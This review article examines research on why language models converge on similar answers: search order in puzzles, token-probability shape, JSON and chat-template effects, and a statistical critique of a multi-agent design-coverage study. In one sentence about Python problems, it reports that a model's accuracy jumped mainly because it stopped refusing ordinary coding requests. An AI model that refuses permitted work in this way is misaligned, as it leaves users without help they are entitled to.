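If the default is the first solution a search finds, then varying the search order between requests should give more varied answers. Hou and Tang tried this in two ways. In the first, they randomly relabelled the puzzle's values and shuffled its facts, then translated the answer back to the original labels. In the second, they left the puzzle unchanged and added an instruction to search in an order that their software drew at random.

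They measured variety as breadth, the effective number of answers divided by the number of solutions. The table shows average breadth, as a percentage, on the 24 symbolic puzzles with six solutions. A model that always gave the same solution would score 17%.

| Prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 34 | 45 |
| "Choose one uniformly at random" | 37 | 35 | 46 |
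| Temperature raised by 0.25 | 41 | 41 | 54 |
| List every solution, then choose at random | 34 | 66 | 70 |
| Randomised presentation | 77 | 78 | 81 |
| Random search order | 73 | 85 | 84 |

With a randomised presentation, Qwen's answers covered the equivalent of 4.6 solutions, up from about 2.5, while the share that were valid barely changed, from 98% to 97%. Across both kinds of puzzle and all the models tested, the two methods raised breadth by 11 to 49 points. In 21 of 22 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a meaningful loss of valid answers, which they had defined in advance as 3 points on the symbolic puzzles and 5 on ZebraLogic. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B on ZebraLogic, where a randomised presentation lowered the share of valid answers by about 4 points.

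Asking for a random choice changed breadth by between −3 and +2 points on the symbolic puzzles, averaged over all puzzle sizes. This fits the search explanation, because a model that stops at the first solution it finds has no others to choose from. Asking for a full list first avoids this problem, and it helped two of the three models. But it made Qwen's answers less varied, and the share of OLMo's answers to these puzzles that were valid fell from 91% to 67%.

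### When the order is not in the text

Hou and Tang also tried three planning tasks adapted from public benchmarks, and the explanation fit those results less well. The first task was to find a meeting time that suits everyone. Hou and Tang removed the original instruction to find the earliest slot, but five of the six models still mostly chose the earliest time that worked, which is a sensible default for a meeting. Shuffling the participants, their appointments and the days did not make any model's answers more varied, presumably because the earliest time is the same whatever order they are listed in.

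Telling the models to try the possible times in a random order did raise breadth in all six, by 14 to 53 points. But in four of them, the share of valid answers fell by about 5 to 10 points.

In the second task, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, "fewest options first" predicted the defaults of the two gpt-oss models but not clearly those of the other four. In the third, planning a trip through several cities, a similar rule failed to predict the defaults of all three models that could do the task. Shuffling the text still made the trips more varied in those three models and the colourings more varied in all six, although two models may have made more mistakes on the colourings. Each task's default therefore seems to depend on an order, but researchers have to work out which one.

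Cues remained fairly reliable. On the three planning tasks, their success rate was at most about 9 points lower for the other solutions than for the default. In some models, however, the measurements were too uncertain to rule out a gap larger than the preset limit of 10 points.

Closed models may respond to order differently. Wang and colleagues changed how the puzzles described earlier looked without changing the solutions. Reversing the four numbers in an arithmetic puzzle hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This doesn't directly contradict Hou and Tang, because every solution to an arithmetic puzzle uses all four numbers, so their order doesn't rank the solutions. Outlining some of the cells on a board in gold shifted the models' choices considerably, and more than it shifted people's, even though half of the outlined cells were wrong answers. The order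 of a list is therefore only one of the features that can matter.

### How probability spreads over the next token

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the lack of variety through the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. They call a token valid if at least one good answer can follow from it, and they describe two ways the probabilities can go wrong.

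One failure is of order, meaning how the model ranks tokens. Ideally every valid token would rank above every invalid one. The researchers tested this with a Qwen model that had just written "In" while writing a short story. They forced each candidate token in turn, let the model finish, and had another model judge the result. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a good story, and so did "Obsidian" at rank 201 and "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002. Many tokens between these ranks led to faulty stories, such as "edible" at rank 43, which turned "In" into "Inedible".

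Top-p and similar cutoffs can't separate good tokens from bad ones when their probabilities overlap, so a loose cutoff admits errors and a strict one discards good tokens. The losses multiply with each step. If avoiding errors means losing a fifth of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the good answers are still possible at the end (0.8 to the power of 10).

To measure how much variety this removes, the researchers used a filter that kept only tokens already judged valid during the first two steps of an answer. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores varied a lot and the judge's ratings matched people's only about 81% of the time.

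The other problem is shape: the probabilities can fall too steeply from one valid token to the next, even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose only the top two tokens are valid at some step, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it, so the probabilities are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. The model picks a valid token 99% of the time, but ten out of eleven of those picks are the top token. The entropy formula gives an effective number of 1.36 valid tokens out of 2. Over ten such steps, there are 1,024 valid sequences, but the effective number is only about 21.

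Raising the temperature would bring the probabilities of the first two tokens closer together, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, when probabilities fall off in this way, keeping a high share of answers valid forces variety to shrink exponentially with the number of choices. The proof depends on that pattern, which they present as a useful simplification rather than an exact description. A model that gave 49.5% to each of two valid tokens would avoid the problem entirely.

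In the simplest test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. They gave the sampling software the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With a suitable temperature, this was enough to produce all the states about equally often, with no invalid answers. The rarely named states were therefore not lost, since the model already ranked them above every wrong answer but gave them too little probability. The same information was not enough for lists of random numbers that had to satisfy a limit on their sum, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

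### Do the two explanations compete?

The two accounts mostly explain different things. The token-level account explains why sampling the same prompt again adds so little variety, but it doesn't predict which answer will be most common. Hou and Tang's account predicts that answer but doesn't explain why ordinary sampling so rarely leads a model to search in another order. A steep distribution at the step where the model first tries a value would explain that, and the order of the list would then determine which value is most likely. Hou and Tang describe their explanation as complementing the token-level one.

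Some of the results match what the token-level account predicts. Raising the temperature by 0.25 added only 2 to 7 points of breadth on the symbolic puzzles. Raising it by 0.5 reduced the share of valid answers by 87 points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b. The same increase had no such effect on Qwen3-1.7B, whose usual settings cut off unlikely tokens.

The accounts seem to disagree about the remedy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that no cutoff based on ranking can fully recover the lost variety, and they suggest changing how models are trained or giving the sampling software other information about which tokens are valid. Their proof applies to a fixed prompt, so it doesn't rule out shuffling a list, which changes the prompt and every probability that follows. Nobody has yet measured the token probabilities at the first trial step of these puzzles under different list orders. That would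 directly test whether the explanations are compatible.

Neither study provides much evidence about open-ended programming. Hou and Tang did not test it but suggest it as a next step. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined one coding problem. The model's ranking mixed correct and incorrect programs, and a few correct programs had most of the probability. Alternatives may also be harder to reach in code than in puzzles. In Jangra and Muresan's contest problems, naming the less common strategy led to its use only about a third of the time.

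A request for a rate limiter doesn't list the five algorithms, so there is no order to shuffle. If the model considers them in some order, that order must come from its training, as the preference for early meetings does. A prompt could still cue a particular algorithm. For instance, it could require an exact limit over any 60-second period, which rules out the token bucket and the fixed and estimated counts, and leaves the sliding-window log as the natural choice. If the model then built a working sliding-window log, that would show it had not lost the design, even if it never chose it when the prompt left the choice open.

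## Do the wording and format of a request narrow the answers?

In Hou and Tang's puzzles, reversing a list changed the models' default even though the prompt recommended no solution. The format of the reply can have a similar effect. Suppose a user asks for the name of a tree in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read. The request favours no tree. If the JSON format still makes "oak" more common, the extra agreement is neither clearly prior-driven nor clearly instruction-driven, because the preference for oak comes from the model but the prompt strengthens it.

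### Measuring agreement with single words

The one-word answers in *The One-Word Census* offer a simple way to test this. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, so the measurement needs no embeddings or judges. In the first version, from July 2026, Tapan Parikh gave 44 models 31 prompts, four times each. Thirty named a category, such as trees or cheeses, and the last was just "Pick a word." The most common reply to that prompt was "serendipity", at 41% of answers. In the October version, which covers 105 models, its share was 46%.

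People agree much less than the models do. For 20 of the categories, the October version compares the models with American students who had listed examples for psychologists around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but 36% of the students' first answers. The tasks differed because the students could list as many examples as they liked.

Each model gets a score called answer-choice surprisal, which is high if other models rarely give the same answers. The surprisal of one answer, in bits, is

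−log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)],

where n is how many times the other models gave that answer, N is how many answers they gave in total, and V is the number of different answers seen, including those of the model being scored. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have infinite surprisal.

As an invented example, suppose the other 43 models gave these 172 answers when asked for a tree:

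| Answer | Times given | (n + 1) / (N + V) | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 87 | 88/176 = 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Maple | 43 | 44/176 = 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Pine | 21 | 22/176 = 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Willow | 21 | 22/176 = 1/8 | 3 bits |

A model that answers "oak" four times scores 1 bit. One that answers "oak" twice, "maple" once and "pine" once scores (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75 bits. "Baobab", which no other model said, would have a surprisal of about 7.5 bits.

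A model's score can also change when only other models' answers change. If every other model that said maple switched to oak, the score of a model that kept saying maple would rise from 2 bits to about 7.5.

Small changes to the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When asked for a gemstone, the 105 models split between diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). When asked for "a precious stone", the 44 models from the earlier version said diamond 88% of the time. Asking those 44 models for an unusual fruit, instead of any fruit, mostly replaced one default with two others. They named 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

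The one-word limit matters less. Oak led 94% of the replies about trees with the limit and 95% without it. Names are an exception. Models most often chose Picasso as the painter when they had to use one word, but Vincent van Gogh when they could write freely.

### The same questions answered in JSON

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated the July census with one change. The prompts asked for JSON in the form {"word": "oak"}, with a placeholder in place of "oak", instead of asking for one word. Parikh then scored each model's JSON answers against the other models' JSON answers.

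Mean surprisal fell by 0.22 bits, from 1.80 to 1.58, which means that a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models. The change was much larger for "Pick a word", where the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

JSON mostly strengthened existing defaults. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and less than 4% of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in plain chat. The three exceptions were categories with weak defaults: Monopoly replaced chess, tango replaced salsa and butterfly replaced ant. JSON may have had little to do with the last change, because *The One-Word Census* reports the same switch in plain chat between July and the autumn.

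The effect also varied between models. The score of DeepSeek V3.2, one of the most distinctive models in plain chat, fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, while that of Claude Sonnet 5, which already gave conventional answers, fell by only 0.05. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme when a test is repeated, but Parikh estimates that this explains just 0.05 bits of DeepSeek's drop. Only six models had score changes too large to be easily explained by chance, and all six became more conventional. Thirteen models scored higher in JSON, but some of them had hardly changed their answers. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits mainly because the other models' answers had moved away from its own, as in the maple example.

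Most of the increase was in agreement between different models. Each model repeated itself only slightly more in JSON, giving an average of 1.6 different answers in four runs of the same prompt, compared with 1.7 in plain chat. Companies are therefore unlikely to have secretly lowered the temperature for JSON requests, since that would have made each model repeat itself much more.

For a single model, though, JSON could change the default answer as well as strengthen it. Parikh selected 144 cases where a model had repeatedly given an answer other than the panel's favourite, and ran each one 20 more times in each format. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them, often towards the favourite. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both said mango in all 20 plain-chat runs. In JSON, Terra always said apple, but Fable still said mango 19 times. JSON also created new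 defaults. When asked for a colour, Fable never said cerulean in plain chat but always did in JSON.

Deleting the JSON request is the same test that separates prior-driven from instruction-driven convergence. Most of the agreement was already there in plain chat, so it counts as prior-driven. The answer "cerulean" disappears without the request, so it fails that test, even though the request never mentions a colour. The simplest description is that a model has a somewhat different prior for each format.

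### Which formats narrow the answers

Parikh ran the same prompts in three other standard data formats (XML, YAML and CSV) and in one nonstandard format, square brackets around a word. The table's surprisal column includes only models that followed the format at least 90% of the time.

| Format | What the reply looks like | Change in mean surprisal | "Serendipity" among answers to "Pick a word" |
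|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | oak | | 41% |
| JSON | {"word": "oak"} | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | oak, between two tags | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | word: oak | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | "word" on one line, "oak" on the next | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Square brackets | oak, in square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

Leaving out models that couldn't follow a format was important. One of IBM's Granite models produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and counting its invalid replies made its surprisal seem to rise by 1.49 bits.

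JSON and XML clearly narrowed the answers. The changes for YAML and CSV were small enough to be due to chance, and the difference between JSON and YAML was statistically significant. Square brackets made the answers more varied. Parikh suggests the brackets might look like a fill-in-the-blank game, but has no evidence for this.

Software can also enforce JSON by blocking any token that would break the format. Parikh tried this with the 36 models whose providers support it. Their mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when the software enforced it as well. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore comes from how the models respond to the request rather than from blocking tokens.

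### Why tool use is a likely cause

Parikh thinks training on tool use is the main reason JSON and XML narrow the answers while YAML and CSV do not. Developers train models to use tools, such as a web search, by writing structured messages that a program can carry out, often in JSON or XML. Models mostly read YAML and CSV and seldom have to answer in them. Parikh's explanation is plausible because a field in a tool request usually has one expected value. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the city field should contain "Paris", and an original answer would be a mistake. A model that has learned this from many examples might also choose the most standard value for a field where many values would be acceptable.

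All four data formats used the label "word" and gave the model a blank to fill in, so neither feature can explain why only two of the formats had a reliable effect. Instruction length can't explain it either, because CSV had the longest instruction.

They don't rule out pretraining, however. Data files on the web also tend to contain conventional values, so a model could have learned the association before any training on tools. The answers to "Pick a word" support this, since all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, YAML most of all. Parikh thinks both kinds of training contribute. The study used only one wording for each format and tested only finished models. Running the same prompts on checkpoints from before and after tool-use training would be a much more direct test.

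OLMo's public training data contains a possible source of the answer "serendipity". *The One-Word Census* reports that some of the SFT examples about tool use include an invented tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 base model never gave that word in 199 answers to "Pick a word", but after SFT it did so in 14% of them. The evidence is thin because the tool returns the word only 21 times in more than two million examples, the share of "serendipity" answers fell to 2% by the end of training, and a smaller OLMo model never gave the word.

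None of the census prompts is about software, so these results can't show whether a field called "algorithm" makes the token bucket a more common choice than an open request does. That would be useful to know because coding agents make many of their choices in structured messages.

### The chat template

The chat template is another kind of format, and it is present in almost every conversation. It consists of markers that software adds to show who wrote each message and where the reply should begin. Users don't normally see it and can't remove it.

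In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the chat template. The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, finishing stories and recommending books. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, the researchers asked for random news 1,024 times. Most of the headlines written with the template were about science, while those written without it also covered sport, health and politics.

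The special markers are only part of the cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones made the answers only slightly more varied. Plain labels such as "user:" and "assistant:" gave much less variety than the bare request, so anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant seems to narrow the answers. Answers also became less varied when Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of a base model's answer. Yun and colleagues found that the template also made the next-token probabilities more concentrated early in the reply.

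Some of the extra variety without a template may come from texts that don't answer the request, as with base models. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models short openings such as "Actually," with no template. The models wrote about topics ranging from law to cooking, and between 2% and 10% of the texts, depending on the model family, got stuck repeating a phrase. With a template, an opening such as "Let's think step by step" often led the model to ask what the user wanted to think about.

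To test whether the mismatch with training explains the difference, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary instructions with no template, then tested it without one. On eight of the nine tasks, its answers were more varied than those of a model trained and tested with the template. It solved slightly more school maths problems (44% compared with 39%) but did a little worse on short Python exercises (13% compared with 16%). The template can therefore reduce variety even when each model gets the format it was trained on. The measurements of variety don't separate good answers from bad ones, so they can't show how much of this variety a user would want.

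*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven instruction-tuned models gave answers that were 14% to 48% less comprehensive when told to avoid commas, the word "the" or other common features of text. Base models showed no consistent loss. The "collapse" in the title refers to how much a single answer covers, not to how much different answers have in common.

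### Taking the guidance out of a maths problem

The JSON and template studies change the form of a request. d'Aliberti and colleagues, whose main experiments showed RLVR narrowing models' correct solutions, also tested what happens when a prompt contains advice about how to solve the problem. One of their tasks gives the model an equation and a menu of operations, and asks for a sequence of operations that solves it. For example,

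x/2 − 9 = −1

has at least two good solutions. The model can add 9 to both sides and then multiply by 2, or multiply by 2 first and then add 18. Both give x = 16, but the checker counts them as different solutions because the steps in between are different.

At the harder levels, the original prompts included guidance about the order of the operations. With these prompts, almost any two correct answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave to the same problem used the same steps. The researchers then removed the guidance but kept the equation, answer format and checker the same. They collected 64 answers per problem with each prompt. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they calculated the expected number of different solutions among eight correct answers.

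Without the guidance, that number rose by about 0.87 for GPT-5.6 Sol at both of the harder levels, from roughly one solution to nearly two. For GPT-5.4, it rose by 0.79 at one level and 0.20 at the other. The results for Grok 4.3 were inconclusive. Each level had only 16 problems, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

This is close to an ideal test of whether convergence comes from the prior or from instructions, because the same model solves the same problems and only the advice changes. Instructions caused part of the convergence in the two GPT models, so taking more samples can be the wrong way to look for alternatives. In the 512-answer test, which presumably used the original prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol found only about one correct solution per problem at these levels.

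Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, gave the opposite result. After RLVR, it used the same steps in every pair of correct answers that the researchers could compare, with or without the guidance. Removing the guidance hardly changed how many problems it solved. This was true even of a version trained with the aim of preserving different solutions. By the deletion test, this model's convergence is prior-driven.

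A similar test with Python problems shows why accuracy has to stay stable. When the researchers removed a working example along with the guidance, the standard RLVR model went from solving most of the problems to solving none, so there was no variety among correct answers to measure. In a separate test of two prompts for the same Python code, the simpler prompt raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy at one level from 0.3% to 100%, mainly because the model stopped refusing, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59% to 17%.

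Differences in size, training and how much the models reason before answering could all explain why Qwen and the GPT models differ on the equations. Qwen may have learned the recommended order during RLVR. The researchers used the same prompt template for training and testing, so the training prompts probably contained the guidance too. If so, Qwen's default began as an instruction, and thousands of rewarded attempts made it part of the prior. Training a second copy without the guidance would show whether that happened.

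## Does convergence caused by instructions differ from convergence caused by training?

Deleting an instruction, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did with their equation puzzles, shows whether it caused the convergence. A different test is needed to show whether prior-driven and instruction-driven convergence respond differently to other changes, such as extra text in the prompt. Vigraham ran such a test with teams of software-design agents in a May 2026 paper, and concluded that extra text can reduce the prior-driven kind but not the instruction-driven kind.

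### Scoring what a team discusses

Vigraham listed five to ten trade-offs, or decisions with reasonable arguments on more than one side, for each of ten design tasks. The rate limiter task has six: which algorithm to use, whether to build a limiter or reuse an existing one, how to deploy it, how finely to lock shared data, how to clean up old entries and how to separate the code from its storage.

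Each team was five copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own persona, that worked on a task in parallel without communicating. A final step combined their work. Another copy then read the full record and decided whether the team had discussed each listed trade-off, citing evidence from the text. Trade-off coverage is the fraction of listed trade-offs that a team discussed. A team that discussed three of the rate limiter's six trade-offs would score 0.5, whichever algorithm it built.

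Each task had seven conditions with 20 runs each. In one, the prompt contained only the task. In the others, it also contained an artefact, introduced by a sentence saying that a previous team had worked on the problem. Five kinds of artefact came from a "seed" team that had attempted the same task:

- The transcript was the complete record of the seed team's deliberation.
- The trade-off list named the team's decisions, with the options and reasons for each.
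- The design document was a polished summary written by a language model.
- The list of rejected designs, which Vigraham calls anti-patterns, contained only the options the team had decided against.
- The code was the finished program without any explanation.

The sixth was an unrelated technical document, included to show what adding any text at all would do.

### Large gains on one task, losses on most others

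The table shows coverage without an artefact and how much each artefact changed it.

| Task | No artefact | Rejected designs | Irrelevant document | Code | Transcript | Design document | Trade-off list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter | 0.033 | +0.667 | +0.358 | +0.333 | +0.558 | +0.158 | +0.175 |
| Publish/subscribe broker | 0.281 | +0.025 | +0.006 | −0.013 | −0.050 | −0.081 | +0.013 |
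| Task queue | 0.308 | 0.000 | +0.017 | −0.100 | −0.075 | −0.092 | +0.150 |
| Distributed scheduler | 0.310 | −0.035 | −0.045 | −0.080 | −0.130 | −0.070 | −0.005 |
| Machine-learning training pipeline | 0.356 | −0.050 | +0.087 | −0.100 | −0.125 | −0.062 | +0.075 |
| Network congestion control | 0.400 | +0.019 | +0.025 | −0.144 | −0.106 | −0.044 | −0.062 |
| Database storage engine | 0.406 | +0.044 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.138 | −0.100 | +0.050 |
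| Video streaming | 0.406 | +0.037 | +0.137 | −0.056 | −0.131 | −0.044 | −0.050 |
| Kubernetes operator | 0.475 | −0.044 | −0.006 | −0.150 | −0.219 | −0.150 | −0.119 |
| LRU cache | 0.540 | +0.030 | −0.020 | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.010 | −0.080 |

The rate-limiter teams discussed about four listed trade-offs per run when they had the list of rejected designs, compared with about four across all 20 runs when they had no artefact. Even the irrelevant document raised the average to more than two per run.

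Teams designing an LRU cache discussed the most without help. A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, and an LRU (least recently used) cache makes room when full by discarding the item that has gone unused the longest. Designing one is as much a textbook exercise as designing a rate limiter, but Vigraham argues that it prompted more discussion because it has no dominant design: programmers can use Python's ready-made ordered dictionary or combine a hash map with a linked list, and they also have to decide how to handle several threads.

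On most other tasks, artefacts did more harm than good. For example, teams designing a Kubernetes operator discussed nearly four of eight trade-offs without help, but only about two when they had a transcript. Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many machines, and its *Operator pattern* page describes an operator as an extension that automates the work of a person looking after a particular application.

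These losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding the rate limiter, 11 of the 54 comparisons showed a statistically significant fall and one showed a significant rise. If artefacts had no effect, one or two significant falls would be typical. The comparisons for each task share a baseline, so they are not independent, but transcripts reduced coverage on all nine tasks.

Vigraham explains both results by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to information that comes first or stands out. An artefact introduces a competing option to a team that would otherwise go straight to a default, but it draws a team that would already consider several options towards the earlier team's approach. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how this could happen in a model. In a list of ideas for fitness products, an early device that tracks progress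 may lead to more ideas about tracking progress.

Naming what to avoid may anchor a model less than showing it a finished design. The list of rejected designs produced the largest gain and no significant losses. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that surprising or negatively framed keywords helped somewhat to move language models away from familiar ideas, but the models' ideas still came from a limited range.

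### Telling the agents which design to use

To create convergence through instructions, Vigraham rewrote the prompts for two tasks, the LRU cache and the distributed scheduler, which shares out jobs among several machines. The scheduler prompt had four versions:

- The open version asked only for a distributed task scheduler.
- The mild version added that most implementations use a central coordinator, which worker machines repeatedly ask for jobs.
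- The strong version told the agents to use that design.
- The extreme version supplied code for a standard implementation and told the agents to extend it.

Each version again had all seven conditions, with 20 runs per condition. In the table, the "average effect" is the average change in coverage from adding an artefact.

| Prompt | Scheduler coverage | Average effect | LRU cache coverage | Average effect |
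|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.275 | −0.058 | 0.440 | +0.042 |
| Mild | 0.195 | +0.008 | 0.420 | 0.000 |
| Strong | 0.125 | +0.008 | 0.370 | +0.018 |
| Extreme | 0.105 | −0.027 | 0.440 | −0.102 |

The instructions clearly narrowed the scheduler teams' discussions, from almost three of the ten trade-offs to about one, and artefacts did not reverse this. Under the extreme prompt, the list of rejected designs lowered coverage by 0.025 and the transcript lowered it by 0.055. On the rate limiter, where coverage started even lower, the same kinds of artefact had raised it by 0.667 and 0.558 respectively.

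On the LRU cache task, by contrast, coverage fell slightly under the first two instructions, then returned to its starting level under the extreme one. Vigraham suggests that the task has too many open decisions for a prompt to suppress the discussion completely. The effect of artefacts did change, however. They raised coverage slightly on average with the open prompt, but all five with published results lowered it with the extreme prompt, code by as much as 0.160.

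From these results, Vigraham concludes that convergence caused by training works differently from convergence caused by instructions. New text can disrupt a model's prior, but a document about rejected designs can't override an instruction, because the instruction is a constraint that is part of the task. When a system gives agents narrow roles or a fixed architecture, extra documents therefore probably won't restore the exploration those instructions removed.

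The paper's main statistical evidence comes from two correlations. Across the ten original tasks, baseline coverage had a correlation of −0.82 with the effect of the best artefact, so artefacts helped most where teams had discussed least. Across the eight combinations of task and prompt in the second experiment, the correlation between baseline and effect was −0.07. Vigraham calls this difference the clearest evidence that natural and induced convergence have different mechanisms.

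### One task produces the correlation

The correlation of −0.82 depends almost entirely on the rate limiter task. Without it, the correlation is about −0.23. The other nine tasks have baselines between 0.281 and 0.540, and the best artefact for each changed coverage by between −0.006 and +0.150. The rate limiter has a baseline of 0.033 and a change of +0.667, and a single point that far from the rest can produce a strong correlation by itself.

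A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme points because it uses only the order of the tasks. For the best artefacts, it is about −0.37, not the −0.62 that Vigraham reports. That figure is much closer to the rank correlation for average effects, so the paper may have used the same number twice.

The two headline correlations also measure different things, since the −0.82 uses the best artefact for each task and the −0.07 uses the average effect of all the artefacts. In the first experiment, the correlation for average effects is −0.84, or about −0.37 without the rate limiter.

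The second experiment omitted the rate limiter, so −0.37 is the fairer figure to compare with −0.07. With eight data points, a 95% confidence interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.74 to 0.67, and the true uncertainty is larger because the points come from two tasks. The drop that Vigraham attributes to a different mechanism may therefore be due only to omitting the rate limiter.

All six artefacts significantly raised coverage on the rate-limiter task, most of them by a wide margin. But no other task had a natural baseline below 0.28, so the experiment can't show whether artefacts help whenever baseline coverage is low or whether something else about rate limiters caused the increase.

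One possible explanation is Vigraham's scoring. The trade-off names on the rate-limiter list did not match the agents' vocabulary at first, so Vigraham revised them. The correction was sensible, but it affected the one task that the correlation depends on. If some mismatch remained, the judge might have missed relevant discussion in the baseline runs, and artefacts from a seed team might have raised the score partly by giving the agents the list's vocabulary.

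### Why low scores tend to rise

Even with many more tasks, both quantities being compared would still depend on the baseline, because an artefact's effect is the coverage with it minus the coverage without it. If the baseline runs happen to produce unusually high coverage, every artefact for that task will look worse than it is.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call this mathematical coupling. Suppose a first measurement U₁ and a second measurement U₂ have nothing to do with each other but have the same variance, σ². The covariance between the change, U₂ − U₁, and U₁ is −σ², and the change has a standard deviation of √2 σ. The correlation is therefore

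−σ² / (√2 σ × σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

A strong negative correlation can thus appear between two quantities with no real connection. Most repeated measurements are related, so the problem is usually smaller than this. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the general formula,

corr(Y₁ − Y₀, Y₀) = (r s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2 r s₀ s₁),

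where Y₀ and Y₁ are the scores before and after, s₀ and s₁ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. If the two scores vary equally, the result is negative whenever r is below 1. They recommend including the baseline as a predictor in the analysis instead of relying on the change alone.

For the LRU cache, for example, coverage with Vigraham's open prompt was 0.540 in the first experiment and 0.440 when the prompt was run again for the second. Vigraham describes a difference of this size as normal for blocks of 20 runs. But if the first experiment's baseline had also been 0.440, the average effect of its artefacts would have been about +0.07 instead of −0.03, even though the runs that used them would have been the same.

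Such noise could explain the entire negative relationship. The effect sizes in the paper imply that coverage varied between runs of the same task with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an average over 20 runs is typically off by about 0.04. This noise would account for nearly a quarter of the variance in the nine baselines other than the rate limiter's. If artefacts had the same true effect on all nine tasks, noise alone would make their measured effect fall by about 0.023 for every 0.1 increase in baseline, which is more than the actual average fall of about 0.014. Blomqvist's method, a standard correction that Chiolero and colleagues describe, would therefore remove the negative relationship altogether. Nine tasks are too few to rule out a relationship, but they provide no good evidence of one.

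Noise can't explain a gain of 0.667 on the rate limiter, but the limits of the scale explain some of the contrast with other tasks. A score of 0.033 can fall by at most 0.033, so an artefact with any sizeable effect on the rate limiter had to raise its score. Clifton and Clifton warn about such floor effects in change scores.

Vigraham suggests running a task once without artefacts, then adding them if coverage is below 0.1 and leaving out relevant ones if it is above 0.3. But with a standard deviation of 0.18, a single run is too noisy to distinguish these cases reliably. A task with a true average of 0.31 would score below 0.1 in roughly one run out of eight.

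### The scheduler had nothing to lose

Two kinds of team had low coverage, and artefacts helped only those whose convergence came from training. This central comparison seems persuasive even without the correlations, but the difference in task could also explain the result. The teams whose convergence came from training worked on the rate limiter, while those whose convergence came from instructions worked on the scheduler.

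Artefacts did not help the scheduler teams even when the prompt left the design open. In the first experiment all six lowered coverage, and in the second they lowered it by 0.058 on average. The scheduler task therefore can't show that instructions stop artefacts from working, because there was no benefit to block. Showing that would require a task where artefacts do help when the design is left open. The rate limiter is the only clear example in the study, but Vigraham never told the rate-limiter teams which algorithm to use.

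The results are also less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Under the strong scheduler prompt, the irrelevant document raised coverage by 0.085, from 0.125 to 0.210. If real, this increase would restore more than half of the coverage the instruction had removed. But with 20 runs in each condition, the margin of error is roughly ±0.1, so the increase could easily be chance. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, although it would have detected one as large as the gains on the rate limiter.

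For the LRU cache, the same margin makes the small changes in coverage hard to interpret. The instructions may have had little effect on coverage at all, so the minimum level of discussion that Vigraham suggests the prompt can't suppress may not exist. By contrast, the change in the artefacts' average effect, from +0.042 to −0.102, is probably larger than chance would produce in a single planned comparison. However, it is the most striking of several possible comparisons, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for it.

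The extreme prompt also changes two things at once by supplying code and telling the agents to extend it. In the first experiment, code from an earlier team reduced the scheduler teams' coverage by 0.080 even though the agents were not told to use it. Some of the effect that Vigraham attributes to obeying an instruction may therefore come from anchoring on an example.

### Talking about a design and building one

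The difference between what a team discusses and what it builds matters most for the list of rejected designs. If a seed team chose a token bucket, its list would probably contain the sliding window and the other algorithms it rejected, with reasons. A new team that reads the list gets several trade-offs to discuss, but also arguments for choosing the token bucket. Coverage could therefore rise to 0.700 while every team still built the default.

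Vigraham describes the list differently, as an instruction to agents not to just use a token bucket. That would be a direct argument against the default, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's definition of the list as the alternatives a team had rejected. The final designs would show which description is right, but the paper does not report them.

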